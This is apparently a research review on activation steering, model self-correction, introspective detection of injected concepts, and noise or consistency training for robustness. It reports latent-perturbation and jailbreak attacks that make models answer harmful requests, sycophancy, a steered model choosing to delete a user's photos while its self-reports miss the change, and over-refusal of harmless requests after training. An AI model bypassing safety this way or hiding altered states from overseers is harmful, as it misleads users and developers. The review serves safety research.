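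In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins, and the English one was the largest. Finlayson and colleagues got firmer numbers by steering English text towards Chinese, using either a fixed strength tuned in advance or a strength chosen for each token so that the activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring basin. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the model's top choice for the next token was Chinese 74.8% of the time with the fixed strength and 77.9% with the adjusted one. The best possible strength for each token would have reached 82.4%. The improvement is small, but it came from aiming at the basins, so their positions probably affect what the model writes.

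If refusal works in the same way, a model's built-in correction can keep its output coherent without preserving its values. A disturbance fades if it doesn't cross the boundary between refusing and complying, but one that does can leave the model in a state as stable as the original. The model then continues fluently with the wrong choice unless it retracts its answer in writing. Training the model to return to natural-looking activations would not fix this, because the activations already look natural. The training target would have to be the undisturbed model's behaviour on the same request.

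### Could any text produce a steered state?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, steering produces activations that no prompt can produce.

1. A model with a limited context window can read only finitely many prompts. At any layer, their activations are therefore separate points in a continuous space.
2. Take the steered activation of one prompt and the natural activation of another. The squared distance between them is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
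3. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero on so thin a set of weights that a random draw has no chance of landing there.
4. The distance is not zero for all weights, so two such activations almost never coincide. Adding up a probability of zero over all pairs of prompts still gives zero.

The theorem covers random steering vectors and those computed from average differences between prompts. Someone could choose a vector that makes one activation exactly match another prompt's, but the activation at the next token would almost surely differ.

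The proof reasonably assumes that the network's activation functions are real-analytic, as GELU is, that its initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, and that training takes finitely many steps. The greater limitation is that the theorem rules out only exact matches. It applies equally to a steering vector a millionth as long as the activation, which would hardly change what the model writes. It also doesn't account for rounding in computer arithmetic, which could make two different activations identical. Mishra and colleagues leave rounding and near matches to future work.

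Their experiments better show how far apart the states are. The researchers used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. In three small models, it recovered prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers instead took the closest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering. Steering had therefore moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of a different one, at least among prompts of the same length.

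Text can still have nearly the same effect as a steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) started with a vector that makes models answer English prompts in German. Akar added it to the activations at the tokens between the user's message and the answer, and recorded the resulting activations at four layers. Akar then searched for 20 tokens that, placed after the user's message, brought the activations at the same positions as close as possible to the recorded ones.

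With these suffixes, Gemma 2 2B answered 86.7% of 30 prompts in German, compared with 90% when Akar added the vector itself at those positions. Qwen3 1.7B answered 96.7% in German. The distance to the recorded activations fell at first but changed little after about 100 of the 250 search steps. The suffixes therefore reproduced the behaviour without exactly reproducing the state, as one would expect from the theorem. Getting closer to the state still seemed to help. When the search instead optimised for answers that began with a particular German sentence, only 36.7% of Gemma's answers were in German.

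German is an easy case, because anybody can get a model to answer in German by asking. A match in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the suffix and the vector work the same way inside the model. The match does show that the theorem cannot settle whether training on text prepares a model for steering. That depends on whether the later layers process the two states alike, which they can do even when the states are similar but not identical.

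### Disturbances that grow

Rewording a question also changes a model's activations, but the new activations come from real text, so there may be nothing unnatural for the layers to correct. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and reworded them in six ways, such as adding a distraction or changing the sentence structure. Qwen3-32B got 193 of 2,394 reworded versions wrong, and Gemma 4 31B got 185 of 2,568.

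For each reworded question, they compared the activation at the end of the prompt with the one for the original question. Three numbers predicted failure across all six kinds of rewording: the right answer's margin over the next-best answer on the original question, the distance between the two activations at the start of a short stretch of layers, and the factor G by which this distance grew across the stretch. The stretch ran from layer 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen and from 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma. On new questions reworded in a way the predictor's training data didn't include, the AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma, compared with 0.869 and 0.787 using the margin alone.

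The internal measures may be less useful than these figures suggest. Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same set of questions. On a second set, where Qwen failed only 15 times, the lead alone reached 0.956, compared with 0.926 for the original three-number predictor.

The growth was more than simple amplification. Hu and colleagues split it into two parts,

G² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

where q measures how much the layers stretch or shrink the original difference, and ρ measures how much new difference they add at right angles to it. When they compared failed and successful rewordings of the same question in Qwen, the ρ² term made up about 87% of the gap in G². The layers were turning the disturbance into something new, so subtracting the original disturbance later would not have undone most of the extra growth.

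The rewordings did not share a single direction that led to failure. In one test on Qwen, the researchers replaced the direction of the sideways part of a failed rewording's change with that from a successful rewording of the same question, without altering the change's size or growth. This corrected 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions. The harmful direction depended on the question and even on the order of the answer options. In a later experiment with four orders, 28 of the 32 rewordings that ever failed did so in only one order. Blocking one fixed direction would therefore miss many of these failures.

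Moving the activation back towards that of the original question often helped. At layer 54 in Qwen, moving it halfway corrected 51% of failures, and moving it all the way corrected 81%. On a smaller set of failures, equally long moves in random directions corrected only about 3%. In Gemma, however, replacing the activation at layer 38 with the original one reduced the difference at layer 45 but corrected only 4 of 24 failures. The replacement covered only the last token, so information about the reworded question was still available to later layers from the other tokens. A recovery method judged by distance to undisturbed activations could therefore score well while the model still gives the wrong answer.

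## How untrained models notice and correct disturbances while writing

A disturbance that a model's layers do not cancel can change what the model writes. Some models then correct themselves in the text, although nobody trained them to do this under steering. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. In their study of five models, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from probability to body positions and then wrote that it had made a mistake.

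### How often models restart

The researchers asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. They added a vector for an unrelated concept to the residual stream at every token of the answer. They left out abstract concepts because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal. Weak vectors had hardly any effect and strong ones produced gibberish, so for each vector they searched for the strength at which the model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average.

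An answer is a recovery if it explicitly restarts and its last attempt scores higher than its first, so

recovery rate = restart rate × share of restarts that improve

Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models recovered in less than 1% of answers. No restarts occurred in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering must have caused them. The effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders, since Llama 3.3 70B also recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers when steered with directions taken from Wikipedia articles.

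The gap between the models is harder to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B 41% of the way through its layers and the other models 48 to 62% of the way through, so it had more layers left in which to respond. They chose the 70B model's layer partly because the self-corrections were clearer there. The models differ in training as well as size.

When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, its recovery rate rose to 14.8%. This was because it restarted more often, in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%. About half of the restarts still failed to improve the answer.

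McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model involved in recovery. They compared sparse autoencoder features on correct and shuffled question-and-answer pairs, and picked out 26 that differed. Setting these to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting similarly active random features to zero gave a rate of 4.2%. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but about half were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so they are not simply detectors of digressions.

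### Reading the digression or sensing the steering

Llama might restart because it detects the steering in its activations, or because the text it has already written is off topic. To find out, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. When the steering stayed on throughout for the same questions, it restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts improved the answer.

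The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. Most digressions went uncorrected with or without steering. Even without it, Llama continued without an explicit restart in more than 86% of cases.

Reading the text explains less of what happens after a restart, when the steering is still pushing the model towards the irrelevant concept. Language models tend to continue in the manner of what they have just written, so a few relevant sentences might be enough to keep the answer on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries. For each, they took a relevant passage from an unsteered answer, the same length as Llama's corrected text, and had the steered model continue from it. A judge then scored only the continuation.

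| Text scored, with steering on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no relevant passage before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a passage from an unsteered answer | 30.4 |
| Llama's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The borrowed passage raised the score by about 22 points and the natural correction by about 46, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of a correction may be an especially strong cue, or that the act of correcting may engage parts of the model that suppress the steering. Selection could also explain some of the gap, because the 447 answers were chosen for having a last attempt that was better than the first, whereas the continuations of borrowed passages included failures.

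### Teaching a smaller model to restart

McKenzie and colleagues then tried to teach recovery to Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely restarts on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote synthetic examples of digression and correction for the same 38 questions. The researchers mixed these with ordinary answers in nine proportions, from 10% to 90% corrections, and trained an adapter on each mixture.

The more corrections the models had seen in training, the more often they restarted under steering. But the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same, even though the training data contained good answers to the same questions.

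No steering was active during this training, which probably matters a great deal. The examples taught the model to respond to a digression in the text while its activations were normal. In the 70B model, restarts under those conditions already succeeded about 95% of the time. It is harder to answer well while the steering vector is still applied, and nothing in the training rewarded that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against training under active steering, which other researchers have tried with adapters.

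The testing method could also have hidden a benefit of training, because the researchers readjusted the steering strength for each trained model so that first attempts were about equally poor across models. If training had made a model's first attempts more resistant to steering, they would have used a stronger vector, and the restart figures would not have shown the improvement.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

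Larger models also seem to resist steering better, though not necessarily by noticing it. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that steering changed the behaviour of larger Llama 2 models less. They suspect that the additional computation after the steered layer outweighs the vector's effect. In all three models they tested, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it, perhaps because safety training had already moved the models close to maximum refusal.

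The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal experiment that tried to make Gemma 3 models answer "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the activations for "owl" minus those for "hawk", added at increasing strengths. Five Python problems measured how much the steering damaged the models' other abilities. Smaller models answered "owl" at strengths that left them able to write code, but the largest models became incoherent before they gave that answer. On two more questions, one about geography and one about planets, the range of usable strengths again shrank with size across the three smallest models.

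Three questions and one simple kind of vector are too few to establish a trend, and a better vector might have worked on the larger models. One reader recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. In the discussion, the author suggests that the result mostly reflects how larger models recall facts. If many layers can each retrieve that a caracara is a falcon, a single vector may not override them all. This would be silent self-repair, which would not require the model to notice anything. It might also protect only facts the model knows well, not its choices about what to do.

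Results from other model families are mixed. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a score that combined successful steering with coherent and varied text. The smaller model scored significantly higher in 8 of 16 configurations and the larger in 2. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in the Pythia family, where steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. Perhaps very small models do not represent many concepts clearly enough for steering to work, while much larger ones have more ways to compensate for the steering.

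### Recognising noise and dropout

Researchers have also asked models directly whether something has disturbed their activations. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used two disturbances that carry no meaning. One was Gaussian noise. The other was dropout, which sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining numbers by

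1 / (1 − p)

so that the average stays the same. They showed eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, two sentences, disturbed what every layer added to the residual stream at the tokens of one sentence, and asked which one they had perturbed. At sufficient strength, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

A model might choose the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. To check for this, the researchers asked easy questions about similar pairs of sentences, such as which one was about animals, while disturbing one sentence in each pair. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would have scored 50%. Every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly.

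Most models could also report a disturbance when they had only one sentence and nothing to compare it with. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the usable range, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well.

Naming the disturbance was much harder. When asked to choose between dropout and noise, Qwen3 32B nearly always answered "dropout", and even at the highest strength it labelled noise correctly only 14.5% of the time. When the researchers offered the synonyms "masking" and "jitter" instead, it labelled noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time. Fifty pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", did not produce the same pattern, so the model seems to associate these disturbances with the words for them. The origin of this association is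 unclear, since the models' technical reports do not mention training with either disturbance.

To locate a disturbance, a model may need to do little more than read a mark that the disturbance leaves on later tokens. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added vectors four times as long as a typical activation to one of nine sentences, after the first block of OLMo 3 32B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was 98.3% accurate, while the model's own answers were at the chance level of 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe's accuracy was 99.1% and the model's was 89.6%.

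Before training, when the weights were random, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. The architecture therefore spreads traces of a disturbance to later tokens without having learned to, and during pretraining the model becomes able to report them. This ability depends on where the disturbance enters. When Rubin and colleagues added the vectors six blocks later, the finished base model located only 37.7% of them.

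### Noticing injected concepts

Steering vectors carry meaning, which makes detection harder to test. A model steered towards bread may mention bread only because the vector makes the word more likely. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a test in which a researcher tells the model that some trials will contain an injected "thought", then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the injections.

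Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the test with Gemma 3 27B. The chat model never reported an injection when there was none. The base model reported one about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so it could not detect injections. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect them first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, although its base version could already locate noise at above-chance rates.

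Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injected vectors to two groups of features. The later group promotes "no" as the default answer. The earlier group responds to injected vectors and suppresses the later one, so the model can answer "yes". They also suspected that refusal training had taught the model to deny having internal states. When they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations, the detection rate at one steering strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

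A model can carry information about an injection that does not appear in its answer. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed a fixed first exchange, then switched the steering off and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Because the text was the same with or without an injection, any information about the injection had to come from the stored keys and values. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

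Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then preceded the question with a document that explained how information travels through the stored keys and values and described Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and to only 0.8% without one. They also applied the model's final scoring step to its intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three.

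The added document shifted answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points, which suggests it did not simply encourage the model to say yes. Answers to questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, so some of the effect may come from uncertainty. The document's benefit also varied between models. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so telling a model about its own internals is not a reliable way to improve detection.

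### Detecting a disturbance without being able to correct it

To correct for a steering vector precisely, a model would need to identify the vector's direction, but models often detect a vector without doing so. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers at the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama detected 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

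Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder could pick out some injected concepts from a list of nine. They accept, however, that this may show only that the injected concept was still influencing the model, not that the model had recognised it. Steering can also produce false reports about other things. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen3 235B reported feeling as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

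A model may be unable to tell whether a disturbance came from its activations or from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested prompts that told the model it was obsessed with some concept, without directly changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these prompts as injections. Both still failed to tell the two apart when given a separate option for manipulation through the text. General sensitivity to anything unusual would explain these results. This sensitivity might be enough to trigger a recovery, but a model that relied on it could also resist a user's unusual instructions.

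Whether models detect a disturbance also depends heavily on the test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight models from seven families, and none did better than chance at saying whether something had altered its computation. The information needed to answer correctly was present in their activations, as in Rubin and colleagues' experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues' positive results may be partly due to an easier task, since they disturbed every layer at once and could make the disturbance as strong as the model could tolerate.

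None of these detection experiments shows that noticing a disturbance helps a model resist it. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering, the models followed the steering more often than before. A disturbance can also change a model's choices without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) steered models along a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Under this steering, Qwen2.5 32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80 to 83% of trials, compared with 16 to 29% when steered towards sadness.

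Ferrara steered the same model during neutral tasks and then asked it what had changed. The model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, although a linear probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the model gave its report. In two smaller models, an adapter learned to name the state correctly on every held-out task, so the models could learn to report it. Without that training, a developer relying on the model's own reports would have had no warning that its choices had changed.

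## Training with random noise and denoising objectives

Trainers can disturb a model's activations during training and reward it for behaving as it would have undisturbed, instead of relying on it to notice the disturbance. Random noise is the simplest disturbance to use because trainers don't have to decide in advance which directions matter. The theory of denoising describes what a network learns from this noise and why that may not protect it against steering.

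### What the best denoiser does

Take a clean vector x, such as a natural activation, and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each of its numbers to get x′. A restorer r sees only x′ and learns to minimise the average of

‖r(x′) − x‖²

Many clean vectors could have produced the same x′. The restorer with the lowest expected squared error returns the average of these vectors, weighted by how likely each one is given x′. This average may differ from the x that the noise corrupted.

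Arponen, Herranen and Valpola (2017), in *On the exact relationship between the denoising function and the data distribution*, proved that with Gaussian noise this average is

r(x′) = x′ + σ² ∇ log p(x′)

where p is the density of the corrupted data and ∇ log p points in the direction in which that density rises fastest in proportion to its value. The restorer moves each point towards places where data are common. It never needs to be told p, because it learns from pairs of clean and corrupted examples. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, had already proved a version for very weak noise, with the density of the clean data in place of p.

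Suppose x is a single number with a normal distribution, mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. Then x′ has variance 1.25, and the slope of log p at x′ is −x′/1.25, so

r(x′) = x′ − 0.25 × x′/1.25 = 0.8x′

A corrupted value of 2 becomes 1.6. Even this ideal restorer only lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.20.

The 0.8 is the clean variance divided by the total variance. If the clean data have a variance of only 0.01 in some direction, the multiplier drops to 0.04 and the restorer removes almost everything along that direction. A denoiser should therefore remove a steering vector that points along a direction in which natural activations vary little, but keep most of one that points along a direction in which they vary widely. Natural activations probably vary widely along the directions for common concepts.

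A denoiser can also restore the wrong choice. Suppose x is −1 for refusing or +1 for complying, with equal probability. With the same noise, the best restorer is tanh(4x′). If a disturbance moves a refusal from −1 to 0.3, the restorer returns 0.83, close to compliance. This is the best guess given x′ alone, because compliance is 11 times as likely as refusal. A language model could do better by using information about the request in its other tokens and layers, which is a reason to train the model itself to cope with noise.

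### Why noise penalises sensitivity

If the noise ε is small, the restorer's output changes roughly in proportion to it:

r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + Jε

where J is the matrix of slopes. Alain and Bengio showed that the average squared error is then approximately

‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of all the squared slopes. The term that mixes the original error with the noise disappears because the noise averages zero. Training with small noise is therefore like training without it while penalising steep responses to the input. In the one-number example, a restorer r(x) = cx has an average error of (c − 1)² + 0.25c², which is smallest at c = 0.8, as before.

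Training with small noise inside a language model similarly flattens the response of later layers. But the penalty treats all directions alike, and a residual stream has thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a noise vector of length L typically has a component of only about L/64 along any given direction, whereas a steering vector of length L lies entirely along its chosen direction. If the response is proportional to that component, the squared effect of the steering vector is about 4,096 times larger. A model can therefore become very robust to noise but remain sensitive to a few directions, such as the refusal direction. DART avoided a similar weakness in robots by fitting its noise to the learner's own errors, and training against worst-case perturbations searches for the sensitive directions.

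### Choosing what to restore

Training a model on perturbed activations also requires choosing a target. One option is to train the model to match its clean activations by penalizing the squared distance between the perturbed and unperturbed states at later layers. This gives the model thousands of values to match at every token, but it trains the model to undo even differences that would not have changed the answer.

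Using the clean output distribution as the target leaves the model free to reach the right output by any internal route. The loss is

KL( p_clean ‖ p_disturbed )

for each next token.

The third possible target is a labelled answer y, with the usual loss −log p(y) computed while the disturbance is applied. Unlike the two clean targets, a labelled answer can teach the model things it did not know. It can also change how the model behaves without any disturbance, so an improvement may not come from better recovery.

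If the undisturbed model generated the label y, training on many such labels is equivalent on average to matching that model's output distribution, because the two losses differ only by a constant. Some methods combine targets. *AttentionDrop* (2025), for example, runs the model twice with independent random disturbances and trains it both to give the labelled answer and to make the two output distributions agree. The labelled answer is needed because two disturbed runs can agree on a wrong answer.

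### Noisy embeddings and noisy hardware

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning models to follow instructions. They drew each number uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by

α / √(Ld)

where L is the number of tokens and d the length of each embedding. For α = 5, 100 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, no number changes by more than 0.008. The target was the labelled answer.

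Adding noise while training Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a small instruction set, raised the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older reference model from 29.8% to 64.7%. Across four instruction sets, the average rose from 57.7% to 72.8%, and scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. The size of the gain depended on the training method. When Jain and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on a compressed version of the same model, using Alpaca again but with ChatGPT as the judge, the share rose from 26.7% to at most 31.4%.

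Jain and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. The noise-trained model fitted its training answers less closely and repeated less of their wording, but it was slightly better at predicting answers from a different instruction dataset. It also wrote longer answers, which judges tend to prefer, though they argue that length does not explain the whole gain. Because noise was added only during training, these results measure the quality of answers produced without noise, not the model's ability to recover from it. Jain and colleagues also warn that further training of Llama 2 Chat may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic text.

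Analog chips provide a more direct test, because their noise is present whenever the model runs. They store weights as electrical conductances and multiply inside the memory, which saves energy but makes every multiplication slightly inaccurate. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports that unmodified language models fell to near-chance accuracy in most settings on two kinds of analog memory, so any damping the layers provide was not enough to offset errors in every layer at once.

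One remedy is to train models under the expected noise, as the Analog Foundation Models project did in 2025. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) instead keeps the original weights fixed and trains only low-rank adapters under the noise. With the paper's corrections for hardware errors, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters predicted new text better across several noise settings. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds attention distillation, which trains the noisy model to match a clean model's attention patterns.

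However, training may not be necessary. The method in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference* raised language models' accuracy by an average of 28.1 percentage points without it. Qwen3-8B and the 14B model Phi-4 came within four points of their normal accuracy with all but the coarsest signal converters, though smaller models remained further below theirs. These tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so they provide evidence about coherence but not values.

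### Random noise against unsafe answers

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a model's values directly by adding a random vector to the activation at one layer while the model responded to harmful requests. They first rescaled the vector to match the activation's mean and spread.

These perturbations have the same mean and spread as the activation, so they are as long as the activation itself. Their relative strength η is therefore 1, although Gu and colleagues describe them as small. Adding one turns the state by about 45 degrees. The next block rescales its input by length, so the original content enters at about 71% of its normal size.

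At the most vulnerable layer, this noise made Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer 45% of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 41%. For 89% and 96% of requests, the noise produced an unsafe answer at one or more layers, but these figures are probably inflated. Each request had about 30 chances to get an unsafe answer, and the judge model agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. When Gu and colleagues used a gradient to aim the vector towards a harmful answer, the rates of unsafe answers at the most vulnerable layer rose to 74% and 82%.

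They collected 4,862 successful attacks on eight models into a benchmark, ASABench, and used 60% of them for training. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds the same kind of random vector δ at the layer l where an attack succeeded. Despite the name, it does not search for the most harmful direction. The loss is

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with δ added at layer l)

where x is the harmful request and y is the safe response that the model gave before the attack. The target is thus a sample of the clean output, and the noise stays on while the model learns to produce it.

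Training lasted only 20 steps, which at the reported batch size means no more than about 160 examples. Gu and colleagues then blended the trained weights with the original ones:

θ = λ θ_trained + (1 − λ) θ_original

They chose the largest λ up to 0.5 that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five percentage points of the original. The attack figures below are averages over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

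| Model | λ | Successful attacks, before → after | GSM8K, before → after | CommonsenseQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 32% → 18% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.5 | 57% → 22% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.3 | 42% → 23% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.5 | 29% → 9% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 40% → 19% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
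| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.1 | 35% → 28% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

Safety improved in every model, and most arithmetic losses were small. But Gu and colleagues could keep only 10 to 30% of the weight change in four of the six models, which suggests that the full change did more damage. They kept the least in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also had the smallest safety gain. The CommonsenseQA scores are also weak evidence that the models kept their abilities, because Gu and colleagues used that benchmark to choose λ.

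The benefit carried over to other harmful requests, though unevenly. On the HEx-PHI set, unsafe answers fell from 63% to 16% in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct but only from 37% to 33% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gu and colleagues do not say whether they added noise in this test. They probably did, because they also report that the Llama model was almost always safe without it.

These gains may not all come from training under noise, because Gu and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same safe responses without noise. Their judge also counted nonsense as safe, and they measured reasoning only without noise, so some of the responses judged safe could have been incoherent. The most important missing test is how the trained models perform under gradient-aimed vectors, which they did not report.

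### Misleading prompts as the corruption

The corruption can also be text. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired clean prompts with versions wrapped in extra text, to which the model should respond in the same way. The wrapper was a user's remark in favour of a wrong answer in the sycophancy prompts, and something such as a role-playing story around a harmful request in the jailbreak prompts.

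Before training, they checked whether clean activations were a useful target. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped questions but replaced its activations throughout the prompt with those from the clean question. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing the activations at only one layer gave 65%.

Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce the clean activations itself. The loss is the average over layers l and tokens t of

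‖ h(wrapped) − h₀(clean) ‖²

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the original model. The original model stays fixed, so the two cannot agree by drifting together. Matching every token made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues used only the stretch of identical text at the end of both prompts.

The alternative trains on outputs. The original model answers the clean prompt, and the model being trained learns to give that answer to the wrapped one. Two of the five models they tested illustrate the results:

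| Test | Original | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: avoids the wrong suggestion | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B: accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B: successful jailbreaks | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B: helps with harmless requests that look harmful | 97.1% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoids the wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
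| Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy on MMLU | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: successful jailbreaks | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: helps with harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

Output consistency and activation consistency did about equally well on sycophancy. Against jailbreaks, output consistency worked much better but caused more refusals of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suggest that a model trained with activation consistency is usually right when it treats a prompt as unsafe, but misses many unsafe prompts.

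The choice of tokens to match may also explain part of the gap. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, the prompts with and without it may share little more than a closing marker, which leaves few activations to match. Even a perfect match does not remove the added text from the stored keys and values, so the model can still attend to it while generating the answer. Output consistency trains the model at those answer tokens.

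In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs moved the activations on wrapped prompts further from those on clean prompts, so a model can behave consistently without its activations being close to the clean ones. Training on activations hardly improved the match in outputs. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with both losses worked no better against jailbreaks than training on outputs alone.

The targets come from the model itself, so they suit its current abilities. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist sycophancy with answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU fell to 66.4%. But consistency training depends on the model behaving well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues removed examples where it did not, because training on them could have made unsafe behaviour more consistent.

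### More internal targets

In 2026, Gautam and colleagues added two training targets for the model's internal states. One matches the activations inside each multi-layer perceptron by cosine similarity, and the other matches each head's attention patterns. Averaged over five models, matching attention patterns cut the rate of sycophantic answers on new questions to 2% of its original level, and matching perceptron activations cut it to 19%. Both reduced the rate more than training on outputs did.

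Outputs were the better training target when the problem developed over a longer text. In one test, the researchers gave a 27B Gemma model harmless biographical facts that together described a historical or fictional person. With 32 facts about a villain, the model claimed to be that person 93% of the time, and its answers to two questions about power became much less safe. The researchers then trained the model on facts about Hitler alone, using its own answers to the questions without those facts as the target. This output consistency training prevented the model from adopting any of the 44 personas. It also stopped the model from adopting harmless ones, so the model may have learned to ignore a kind of context that users sometimes want it to follow.

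Matching the perceptrons also prevented persona adoption, but it lowered safety scores with harmless personas from 90 to 60 out of 100. Matching attention or the residual stream cut the adoption of villain personas by only about half. When a user repeatedly rejected the model, matching any of the three made its frustrated replies worse.

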